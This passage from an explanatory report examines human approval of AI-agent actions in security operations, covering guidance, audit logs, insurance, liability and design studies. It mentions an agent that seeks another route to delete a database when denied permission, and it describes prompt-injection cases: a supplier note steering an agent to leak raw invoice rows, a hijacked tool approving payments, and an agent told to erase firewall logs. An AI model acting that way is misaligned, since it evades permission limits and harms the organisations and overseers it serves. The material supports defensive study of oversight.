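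Other parts of the guidance are more permissive. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the guidance recommends human approval for actions "where the cost of error is high", such as resetting systems and deleting critical records. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD’s ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* summarises the advice as keeping meaningful human oversight of high-impact or irreversible actions, and widening an agent's autonomy only as security controls mature. This agrees fairly well with the earlier comparison of the laptop and the login server.

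Vectra AI objects that government publications on agents have dealt with securing the agents, not with running a SOC that uses them. That is mostly true of the May guidance. But in July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) encouraged organisations to adopt AI to improve their cybersecurity, and again recommended human approval for "high-impact or sensitive actions". Each SOC decides which actions those are. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) more broadly advised individuals to have a person review, approve and monitor what an agent does.

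The May guidance also warns that if software checks an agent's permissions only once, when it starts, an attacker may later exploit an outdated "allow" decision. A manager's standing authorisation can go out of date in the same way. Someone who authorised automatic isolation of a server in January may not have known that the server would be handling every sign-in by June.

In the United States, NIST proposed "control overlays" for AI systems in August 2025, including separate ones for single agents and for teams of agents. An overlay adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls to a particular use. The catalogue already includes dual authorization, which requires two people to approve a sensitive action, but each organisation chooses which actions require it. Federal agencies must follow the catalogue, while most private companies can choose whether to.

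None of this guidance is law for an ordinary company. But after an accident, a court or regulator deciding whether a company was careless may consider what governments were recommending at the time. A company whose SOC let an agent shut down critical systems without human approval would need to justify that decision.

### What an approval log proves

Auditors usually test whether a company follows its own rules. In a SOC 2 audit, a common American review of service providers (the "SOC" does not stand for security operations centre), the company describes its controls and the auditor looks for evidence that they worked. If the company writes that an analyst approves every lockout, the auditor will look for those approvals. If it writes that an agent locks accounts under stated conditions, the auditor can check the conditions instead. An audit may therefore seem to require human approval when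 the requirement comes from the company's own description.

An auditor might pick 25 lockouts and find a name and a time next to each. The control passes, even if the analyst approved all 25 in under a minute. Better records narrow down what happened, but none can prove that the analyst checked:

| Record | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Name and time | Which account clicked "approve", and when | Whether its owner read the request, or was even at the keyboard |
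| A copy of the approval screen | The evidence the agent presented | What the agent left out |
| Time spent on the request | Roughly the longest the check could have taken | Whether the analyst was checking or having lunch |
| Other records opened | That the analyst opened the change schedule, for example | Whether the analyst searched for the right server |
| A written reason | The grounds the analyst was willing to put on file | Whether the analyst copied them from the agent |

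Most logs are designed to reconstruct what the software did. In the design by Vallabhaneni and colleagues, for example, the audit log records the state of the network, the chosen action, the time and the model version. An investigator could use these to learn why the agent recommended a lockout, but would need other records to learn why a person agreed.

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and vendors must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Except for biometric identification, the logging rule doesn't specifically require logs to name a human reviewer. Six months may also be too short, because some state-backed intruders stay hidden for longer.

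An accurate log can still mislead. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an attacker who takes over a minor tool used by a purchasing agent, inherits the agent's privileges and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent made the changes. In another scenario, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security update and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both. If a SOC agent could edit the record of its own approvals, that record would be almost useless to an auditor.

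### What insurance does to the choice

Insurance is a contract, so a requirement for human approval has to come from the policy or from what the company stated when it applied. A SOC needs to check whether its policy covers outages caused by its own software and whether it excludes losses involving AI. Some cyber policies cover accidental outages as "system failure". A broad exclusion for any loss arising from AI could defeat a claim even if a person had approved the action.

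A company that misstates its security controls on an insurance application can lose its coverage. In 2022, after a ransomware attack on International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, the American insurer Travelers sued to cancel the company's cyber policy. Travelers alleged that the company had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at sign-in. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. A company that told its insurer "a person approves all containment" would take a similar risk if its software went ahead at night when nobody responded.

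Insurance can also change whether approval is worthwhile. In the earlier hospital example, an attack that spread from the login server cost $5 million, a needless outage cost $2 million, and the agent was right half the time. If a policy covers attack losses above $1 million but not outages the hospital causes itself, the hospital's own loss from an attack falls to $1 million, while a needless outage still costs $2 million.

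| Reviewers | Cost of asking, uninsured | Hospital's cost of asking, insured | Saving from review | Better choice for the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the phishing trial, 10 minutes | $0.94 million | $0.19 million | $0.46 million | Changes from acting at once to asking |
| Careful and on watch, 5 minutes | $0.44 million | $0.09 million | $0.90 million | Asking, as before |
| Careful but on call, one hour | $2.19 million | $0.44 million | $0.90 million | Changes from acting at once to asking |

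Under this policy, the hospital does better by asking the reviewer, even if the reviewer takes an hour. The insurer bears most of the cost of that delay, about $1.75 million per request, and would much prefer the agent to act at once. It could raise the premium or require faster containment, while the hospital's lawyers might want a named person to approve any outage. If the policy also covered self-inflicted outages above the first $1 million, the saving from the on-call reviewer would fall to $0.45 million, and the hospital would have almost no financial reason to choose between asking the reviewer and letting the agent act at once.

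### Who answers for an approved mistake

Suppose a hospital hires a security provider, and one of the provider's analysts approves an AI agent's proposal to isolate the hospital's login server. The suspicious activity turns out to be the hospital's planned move to a new account system. Patients and regulators will hold the hospital responsible first. The hospital may try to recover its losses from the provider, and the provider from the agent's vendor, but their contracts often cap such claims far below the cost of a hospital outage.

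The analyst is unlikely to pay damages, because in many legal systems an employer is liable to outsiders for its employees' mistakes at work. The AI Act likewise places its duties on the companies that supply and use a system, not on the employee who oversees it. But the analyst could still lose their job. The log may name only the analyst, and not the agent that missed the planned move, the vendor that left the change schedule off the screen, or the manager who put one person in charge of forty customers overnight.

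Approval also gives the vendor a defence. If the agent isolates the server on its own, the hospital can say that the product malfunctioned, but if an analyst approves the isolation, the vendor can argue that the product only made a suggestion and the customer's side made the decision. How well this defence would work depends on the contract and the facts, including whether the analyst had a realistic chance of spotting the error. It still gives vendors a reason, largely unrelated to catching mistakes, to include an approval button.

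The log can also distort the analyst's incentives. It records the analyst's name if they approve a wrong lockout or refuse a correct one. But if they leave the request unanswered while the intruder spreads, the log may show only that the request was pending. Waiting can then be the safest choice for a cautious employee, even though it is often the most expensive one for the hospital.

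## Changes meant to make approval a real check

Researchers and security companies have proposed changing what reviewers see, when they see it, how often an agent asks them for approval, and what the agent is allowed to do. Hardly anyone has tested these changes on the people who would use them. Only one experiment described below compared designs on security analysts, and it included 12 of them.

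The table ranks the proposals by the strength of their evidence, strongest first.

| Change | Best evidence | Tested on security staff? |
|---|---|---|
| Software limits on what the agent can do | Simulated runs in which a limit cut forbidden actions by almost 90% | No, and no reviewers took part |
| Better displays | Experiments with 80 volunteers and with 24 analysts and students | Yes, 12 analysts |
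| A second model that checks each claim separately | A test planned in advance, which clearly helped one of two models | No |
| Judging before seeing the verdict | Research outside security | Only indirectly, in Bono's trial |
| Seeded errors | Bono's trial used them to measure reviewers, but nobody has shown that they make reviewers more careful | Yes, as a measurement |
| Fewer requests | A computer model of a tiring reviewer | No |
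| Comprehension questions before approval | A school pilot without published results | No |

Limits come first because they had a large effect over hundreds of runs, but a well-tested change isn't necessarily the most useful one. Limits only stop actions that somebody has forbidden in advance, so they don't help anyone decide whether the New York sign-in came from an intruder.

### Showing what an action would do

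Human approval is a meaningful safeguard only "if the human can independently see into the loop", according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). Most approval prompts show only the next step.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. Because the auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, nothing in the request shows that the file contains the raw rows.

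The approval display quotes the user's original restriction, shows the exact file and recipient, and explains in one sentence that the file came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Reviewers can open the recorded events behind that sentence. The facts come from a separate recorder rather than from the agent's account of its own work. The reviewer decides whether the request breaks the restriction.

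The researchers tested this on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each used one of four interfaces to judge 12 requests, half of them forbidden, for 960 decisions in total.

| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Correct overall | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 68.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 73.3% | 23 seconds |
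| Also the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 77.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 80.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the evidence. Wrong approvals were another 7.9 points lower when the evidence was organised, after statistical adjustment, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so organising it may have had no effect. It didn't help with violations that depended on several linked steps, where volunteers approved 7 of 30 with the log and 7 of 30 with the organised display.

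Volunteers with more evidence also refused slightly more legitimate requests, which could do harm in a SOC. Suppose an agent makes 100 containment requests and 95 are right. At these rates, reviewers with the short description would stop about 2 of the 5 wrong requests and refuse 8 of the right ones. Reviewers with the best display would stop about 4 and refuse 13. The best display would therefore prevent one or two more needless lockouts but leave five or six more attacks running, which is worse overall if a missed attack does more harm than a needless lockout.

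The real trade-off is probably better than that. The difference in refusals comes from only seven of 120 requests, and reviewers who knew that most requests were right would presumably refuse fewer of them, though they might also stop reading the requests. Hossain and colleagues expect this kind of habituation to be the main danger when violations are rare, but their experiment can't measure it.

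A SOC would also need different software behind the screen. The recorder in this design tracks what the agent did with files, while a SOC reviewer mostly needs to know what somebody else did and why. For the backup server, a good screen would show that the server sends the nightly backup, that the company changed storage providers today, and that isolation would stop tonight's copy. To produce that summary, somebody would have to connect the asset record, the change schedule and the backup log. If the summary were wrong, reviewers might trust it for the same reason they trust the agent. Hossain and colleagues want a follow-up study with deliberately wrong summaries.

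### Explaining the verdict

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four ways of explaining an AI's recommendation. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students with a security background each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each kind of explanation.

| Explanation | Correct judgements | Average time | Workload, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
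| A bar showing the AI's confidence | 65% | 18.4 seconds | 37.5 |
| Two or three sentences of reasons | 71% | 16.7 seconds | 42.1 |
| A counterfactual, showing what would change the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 seconds | 58.3 |
| A confidence bar, with reasons on request | 82% | 19.1 seconds | 49.6 |

With 96 judgements for each kind of explanation, the best kind led to about 17 more correct judgements than the worst. The difference between the top two was not statistically significant.

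These results don't show that any explanation helped people catch the AI's mistakes. The study had no group without an explanation, and Rajhans, who works at Palo Alto Networks, doesn't report how often the recommendations were wrong or how often participants accepted the wrong ones. If most recommendations were right, an explanation could raise accuracy just by making people more willing to agree. Rajhans found that novices sometimes accepted the written reasons uncritically, but the paper doesn't separate the analysts' results from the students'.

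Counterfactuals still seem worth trying. In one example, the reviewer read that the alert would have had a lower priority if the source address weren't on a list of known threats. An analyst who reads this knows what to check first. But a counterfactual covers only facts that the AI considered. If the agent never looked at the change schedule, a counterfactual won't show that the schedule mattered.

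A confidence figure also needs a threshold beside it. An analyst who sees "30% likely to be an attack" may close the alert because an attack seems unlikely. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) uses the rule given earlier for weighing missed attacks against false alarms. If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the analyst should escalate any alert with more than a 1 in 11 chance of being an attack, or about 9%. The paper's display therefore puts a recommendation based on that threshold next to the corrected probability.

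Chowdhury and Tanvir tested the idea in a simulation. They assumed that analysts who saw raw confidence would escalate only when it was above 70%, and that analysts with the new display would follow its recommendation. Under those assumptions, analysts with the new display were bound to miss fewer attacks. They have designed a study with people but haven't run it.

### Making reviewers think first

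A reviewer who has already seen the agent's verdict of "malicious" may look for reasons to agree. One remedy is to ask for the reviewer's own judgement before showing the agent's. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) cites earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance on AI. In Bono's trial, security analysts who never saw the agent's verdicts missed far fewer of the emails it had wrongly cleared. That support is indirect, because no analyst in the trial judged an email first and then saw the verdict.

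This works better for verdict review than for action approval, because a request to disable an account reveals that the agent has judged it compromised. A SOC could avoid this by mixing cases the agent proposes to contain with cases it proposes to close, and asking the analyst what to do about each.

Having analysts judge alerts before they see the agent's verdict also uses up much of the time the agent was supposed to save. If a SOC gets 100 alerts a day and analysts investigate ten of them this way, at 45 minutes each, that takes seven and a half hours, or nearly one analyst's whole shift. Showing analysts the agent's evidence without its verdict would be quicker, but the agent's selection of evidence can still mislead them. A list of suspicious facts about the backup server would suggest theft even if the agent's conclusion were hidden.

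*Stop Pressing 1*, Rita Sabri's poster for the 2026 DEF CON security conference, proposes a "comprehension gate" to stop people approving actions by reflex. Before approving an action, the reviewer predicts in writing what the agent will do. The prediction is then compared with what the agent does, rather than with the agent's description of it.

The study compares this gate with an ordinary confirmation prompt and with questions written by the agent. It includes planted misbehaviour, such as hidden changes to settings, omitted side effects and misleading summaries. It measures how often people catch this misbehaviour and how often they object to harmless requests. The pilot took place in high-school computer science classes, and the published abstracts give no results.

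In another version, software asks targeted questions about what would change and what the risk is. According to a description of one of Sabri's talks, the prototype is "based on 100 students" and the talk will show where the questions cause friction without any real benefit.

Someone who understands an action can still be wrong to approve it. An analyst might pass the gate by correctly predicting that the agent will isolate the file server, yet still mistake the nightly backup for a theft. A SOC would also need questions about the verdict, such as "Who owns this server, and is any change scheduled for tonight?" An analyst can't answer that without opening the records that would expose the mistake. The questions should also come from separate software or a fixed list, because an agent under an intruder's influence could ask only harmless ones, a danger that Sabri's study tests for.

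### Asking less often

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models what happens when an agent asks so often that its reviewer gets tired. The reviewer's reliability r, the probability of catching a dangerous action, depends on ℓ, the number of requests so far:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

The reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first C requests, where C is the reviewer's capacity. Each request after that lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, the chance is 60% at the 45th request and 20% from the 65th onwards.

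Suppose an agent makes 100 requests in a shift, and 10 of them, at random points, are wrong. If the reviewer checks all 100, their average reliability is about 56%, so they catch 5 or 6 of the mistakes. If a filter sends the reviewer only the 40 riskiest requests and lets the rest run, average reliability rises to 94%. If those 40 include 8 of the mistakes, the reviewer catches 7 or 8, so in this example the SOC is safer with fewer approval requests.

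If the 40 requests include only 5 of the 10 mistakes, the reviewer catches fewer than without the filter. The filter helps only if it picks out more than about 6 of the 10, and a random selection would pick out 4, so it must be somewhat good at recognising its own agent's mistakes. Under the same assumptions, splitting the 100 requests between two analysts works better than the filter and catches nearly 9 mistakes.

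Turan ran the model on 125 hand-labelled actions by coding agents. With a reviewer capacity of 25, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous actions through. Sending only 64% of the actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through, the lowest share for that capacity.

Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and that nobody has fitted the curve to real people. The model also assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect, which is clearly too generous. In Bono's trial, analysts with the agent saw its "malicious" verdicts first and still accepted more than half of the wrong ones. Reviewers in the model also never recover, although a break or a change of shift might well help. A SOC can still use the idea that each routine request leaves a reviewer less able to check later ones, but it would have to measure its own analysts to know whether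 their capacity is 25 requests or 250.

### Measuring reviewers with seeded errors

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that repeated approvals can become reflexive long before anything goes wrong. Security teams can check for this without waiting for an incident by planting errors in the decisions sent for approval and seeing whether reviewers catch them. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags to test screeners.

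A SOC could make seeded errors from old cases with known answers. The hard part is collecting enough of them. If a reviewer's true catch rate is r, the number of seeded errors needed to estimate it to within a margin m is roughly

n = 1.96² × r(1 − r) / m².

For a catch rate of 80% and a margin of ten percentage points, that is about 62. The table shows how little a small test establishes when reviewers catch 80% of the errors:

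| Seeded errors | Caught | Plausible range for the true catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 49–94% |
| 30 | 24 | 63–90% |
| 100 | 80 | 71–87% |
| 200 | 160 | 74–85% |

Even a reviewer who catches 20 out of 20 errors in a test could plausibly miss about one in seven over the long run. It takes around 60 errors per analyst to reliably distinguish one who catches 90% from one who catches 70%, so most SOCs could measure their team as a whole but not rank its members.

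If one request in twenty were a seeded error, analysts wouldn't expect one every few minutes. At that rate, a SOC whose agent makes 55 requests a day would collect 100 results in about five weeks, but a SOC whose agent makes two a day would need more than two and a half years. A small SOC would do better to run occasional exercises or rely on a provider that can pool results from many customers.

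Checking 100 seeded errors properly also takes analysts 20 to 67 hours, at 12 to 40 minutes each. A SOC that considers this too much should compare it with the time spent on the whole approval step, which may be achieving nothing.

The catch rate alone isn't enough, because a reviewer who refuses everything will catch every seeded error. A SOC should also count wrongly refused requests, as Hossain et al. and Sabri do. It should vary the seeded errors too, because twenty versions of the backup mistake measure only whether analysts have learned to ask about backups. Some errors should be attacks that the agent has labelled benign.

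Seeding faulty requests to test analysts could cause problems. If an analyst approves one, the software must block it before it locks out a real employee. If managers punish analysts for missing seeded errors, analysts may protect themselves by refusing more real requests. Telling analysts that the errors exist, but not where they are, might keep them alert, but the test results might then overstate how well they usually review requests.

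### Replacing approvals with limits

If reviewers miss too many bad actions, a SOC can prevent the agent from taking some of them. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that limits the model to six actions: block an address, kill a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user, or run a script prepared in advance. The model picks an action and a target, such as an address, but never writes the command.

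Separate software then checks that the action is on the list and that the target has the right format. It builds the command from a template and scans it for forbidden programs and characters. An intruder who plants instructions in a log might still influence which action the model chooses, but shouldn't be able to make it run an arbitrary command.

Another layer uses Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails toolkit to screen incoming text for such instructions. It caught 189 of 200 attacks, compared with 50 for the unprotected model, and wrongly blocked one of 1,000 harmless log lines. Screening raised the median time per call from 0.3 to 14 seconds, which is tolerable in an investigation that takes minutes.

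In a live test with 54 alerts, the agent proposed 41 actions:

- For repeated password guessing, it proposed blocking the attacker's address 36 times, correctly each time.
- For a malicious program that gave an attacker remote control, it proposed killing a process once, but named the wrong target. The format check would have rejected it.
- For misuse of a valid account, it proposed blocking an address four times and never proposed disabling the account.

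Koutidis and colleagues count the four address blocks as a success for the closed list, because the agent's mistake led only to a permitted action. For the SOC, the blocks were still a mistake, because an intruder with a working password can sign in again from another address. The list limits the agent to permitted actions but doesn't check whether it chose the right one. It would also allow a request to disable the chief executive's account, as long as the username was in the right format.

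The system held all 41 actions for manual approval and ran none of them. Nobody tested whether a reviewer would have noticed the four wrong choices.

Hossain and colleagues provide better evidence that limits can prevent harm. They turned the software behind their display into an automatic gate that blocked any action it classified as forbidden or couldn't assess. Without the gate, one agent took a forbidden action in 52 of 120 runs with malicious instructions, and a second agent did so in 58. With the gate, those numbers fell to 6 and 7. The gate also blocked some legitimate work, and each agent completed four fewer of 120 harmless tasks.

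Both agents used small, older models. The gate also needed a complete record of their actions. With parts of the record missing, it detected 64% of violations that built up over several steps, down from 86%. SOCs often have incomplete logs, so their results would probably be closer to the lower figure. The gate also worked because the user had written down what was forbidden. Software can check a rule like "Send summary totals only", but to apply "Don't isolate a server that is just running a backup", it has to identify the activity as a backup.

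Limits can also depend on time and on what an action affects. In Zeltser's matrix, an agent's authority has an expiry date. ISACA's *Managing Malevolent AI Agents* goes further, recommending that software check every action against policy when the agent takes it, and that organisations limit the damage a compromised agent could do. If a server takes on a more critical role soon after a manager authorises its automatic isolation, the authorisation may still have months to run. A check at the moment of isolation could catch the change, provided somebody had updated the server's record.

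### Brandwine's case against repeated review

Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, argued in June 2026 that companies are wrong to treat human review as the gold standard. According to The Next Web, he compared reviewers to emergency-room nurses, who respond to every alarm on their first day but become less disciplined after weeks of false alarms and eventually miss a real emergency. People who repeatedly approve an agent's actions start well, he said, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job".

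Amazon's alternative is to make the person who deploys an agent responsible for what it does, even if they didn't approve each step. Each agent has its own identity, so the logs show what it did on someone's behalf. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions. Each agent also has a maximum set of permissions, which the software narrows for each task.

Francis deSouza, the chief operating officer of Google Cloud, described a shift to "an AI-led defense strategy that's overseen by humans". An opinion piece in SC Media argues for the same shift because the number of agents will grow much faster than the number of people available to approve their actions.

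Brandwine admits that the limits aren't foolproof. An agent that fixates on deleting a database will look for another way to do it if it lacks permission. Amazon has had much better results from explaining to the agent why the action is forbidden than from a bare refusal. Similarly, a SOC agent that can't isolate a server might disable every account that uses it, which is permitted but could do just as much damage. A sensible limit would therefore cap how many employees the agent can lock out, whatever method it uses.

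Companies that keep human approval mostly keep it for serious actions. Cisco's *What Is AI Agent Security* recommends it for critical or irreversible operations, such as financial transfers. In VentureBeat's *Enterprise MCP adoption is outpacing security controls*, Xanthos of Resolve AI, which builds agents for running software systems, says many enterprises still want human review because they fear something going wrong. Xanthos calls this "a good fear". Resolve AI is close to giving agents standing authorisation in a few cases it considers generally safe.

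Amazon's own practice is less one-sided than Brandwine's argument. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that Amazon added reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes after a series of incidents that led to lost orders. Amazon says only one of the incidents directly involved AI tools, when an engineer followed bad advice that an agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki. The engineer didn't catch the error, which supports Brandwine. Amazon still added more human review, presumably because it expected experienced engineers reviewing a limited set of changes to do better.

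The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Brandwine objects to repeated review. The objection applies to a SOC whose agent makes 1,200 containment requests a day, but it is much weaker for one whose agent makes two, especially if one of them concerns the hospital's login server. Brandwine offers experience and an analogy rather than measurements, so it remains unknown how many requests are too many.

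### A second model as the reviewer

Unlike a human reviewer, a language model doesn't get tired after its 300th request. But Liu and Gao found that models, like the people in Bono's trial, are more likely to be misled by reassurance than by alarm.

The researchers gave models functions from real programs, some with a security flaw and some with the flaw repaired, along with notes that appeared to come from a code-analysis tool. Some notes falsely said that a missing safety check was present, and others that an existing check was missing. The study covered 11 model configurations from four vendors and 16,572 audits.

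False assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, and for one model, deepseek-chat, they raised it from 67% to 79%. Models tend to look for a check and find it when told it is missing, but tend not to look when told it is present. Deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances.

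A reviewing model in a SOC could plausibly make the same mistake. If the first agent wrongly reports that a company VPN explains the New York sign-in, the reviewer may accept this and let the case close. If the agent wrongly reports that no VPN was involved, the reviewer may check. The reviewer would then catch needless lockouts but miss attacks, which are usually worse. However, Liu and Gao tested code rather than security alerts, and one of their models showed almost no such asymmetry.

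When asked to check each claim separately, Deepseek-chat refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. Telling a model to be careful within the main task was much less reliable. The best such instruction raised accuracy under false assurances from 64% to 82% on one set of functions, but on new functions the gain was only seven percentage points and could have been due to chance.

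The researchers then had a model check every note in a separate step and list the refuted claims for the main audit. In a test on 300 new pairs of functions, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy from 54% to 66% when the notes gave false assurances, with no loss when the notes were true. A second model, qwen-plus, improved from 78% to 84% on false assurances, but the gain was not statistically significant. It may also have become slightly worse at finding flaws when the notes were true.

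A SOC that uses a second model should therefore have it check the agent's claims one at a time, starting with the reassuring ones, before it sees the overall case. For the sign-in alert, the first task would be "Find the record showing that this address belongs to our VPN" rather than "Do you agree that this alert is harmless?" The list of refuted claims could also go to a human reviewer to show them where to look. This would combine a better display with a second model, but nobody seems to have tested it on analysts.
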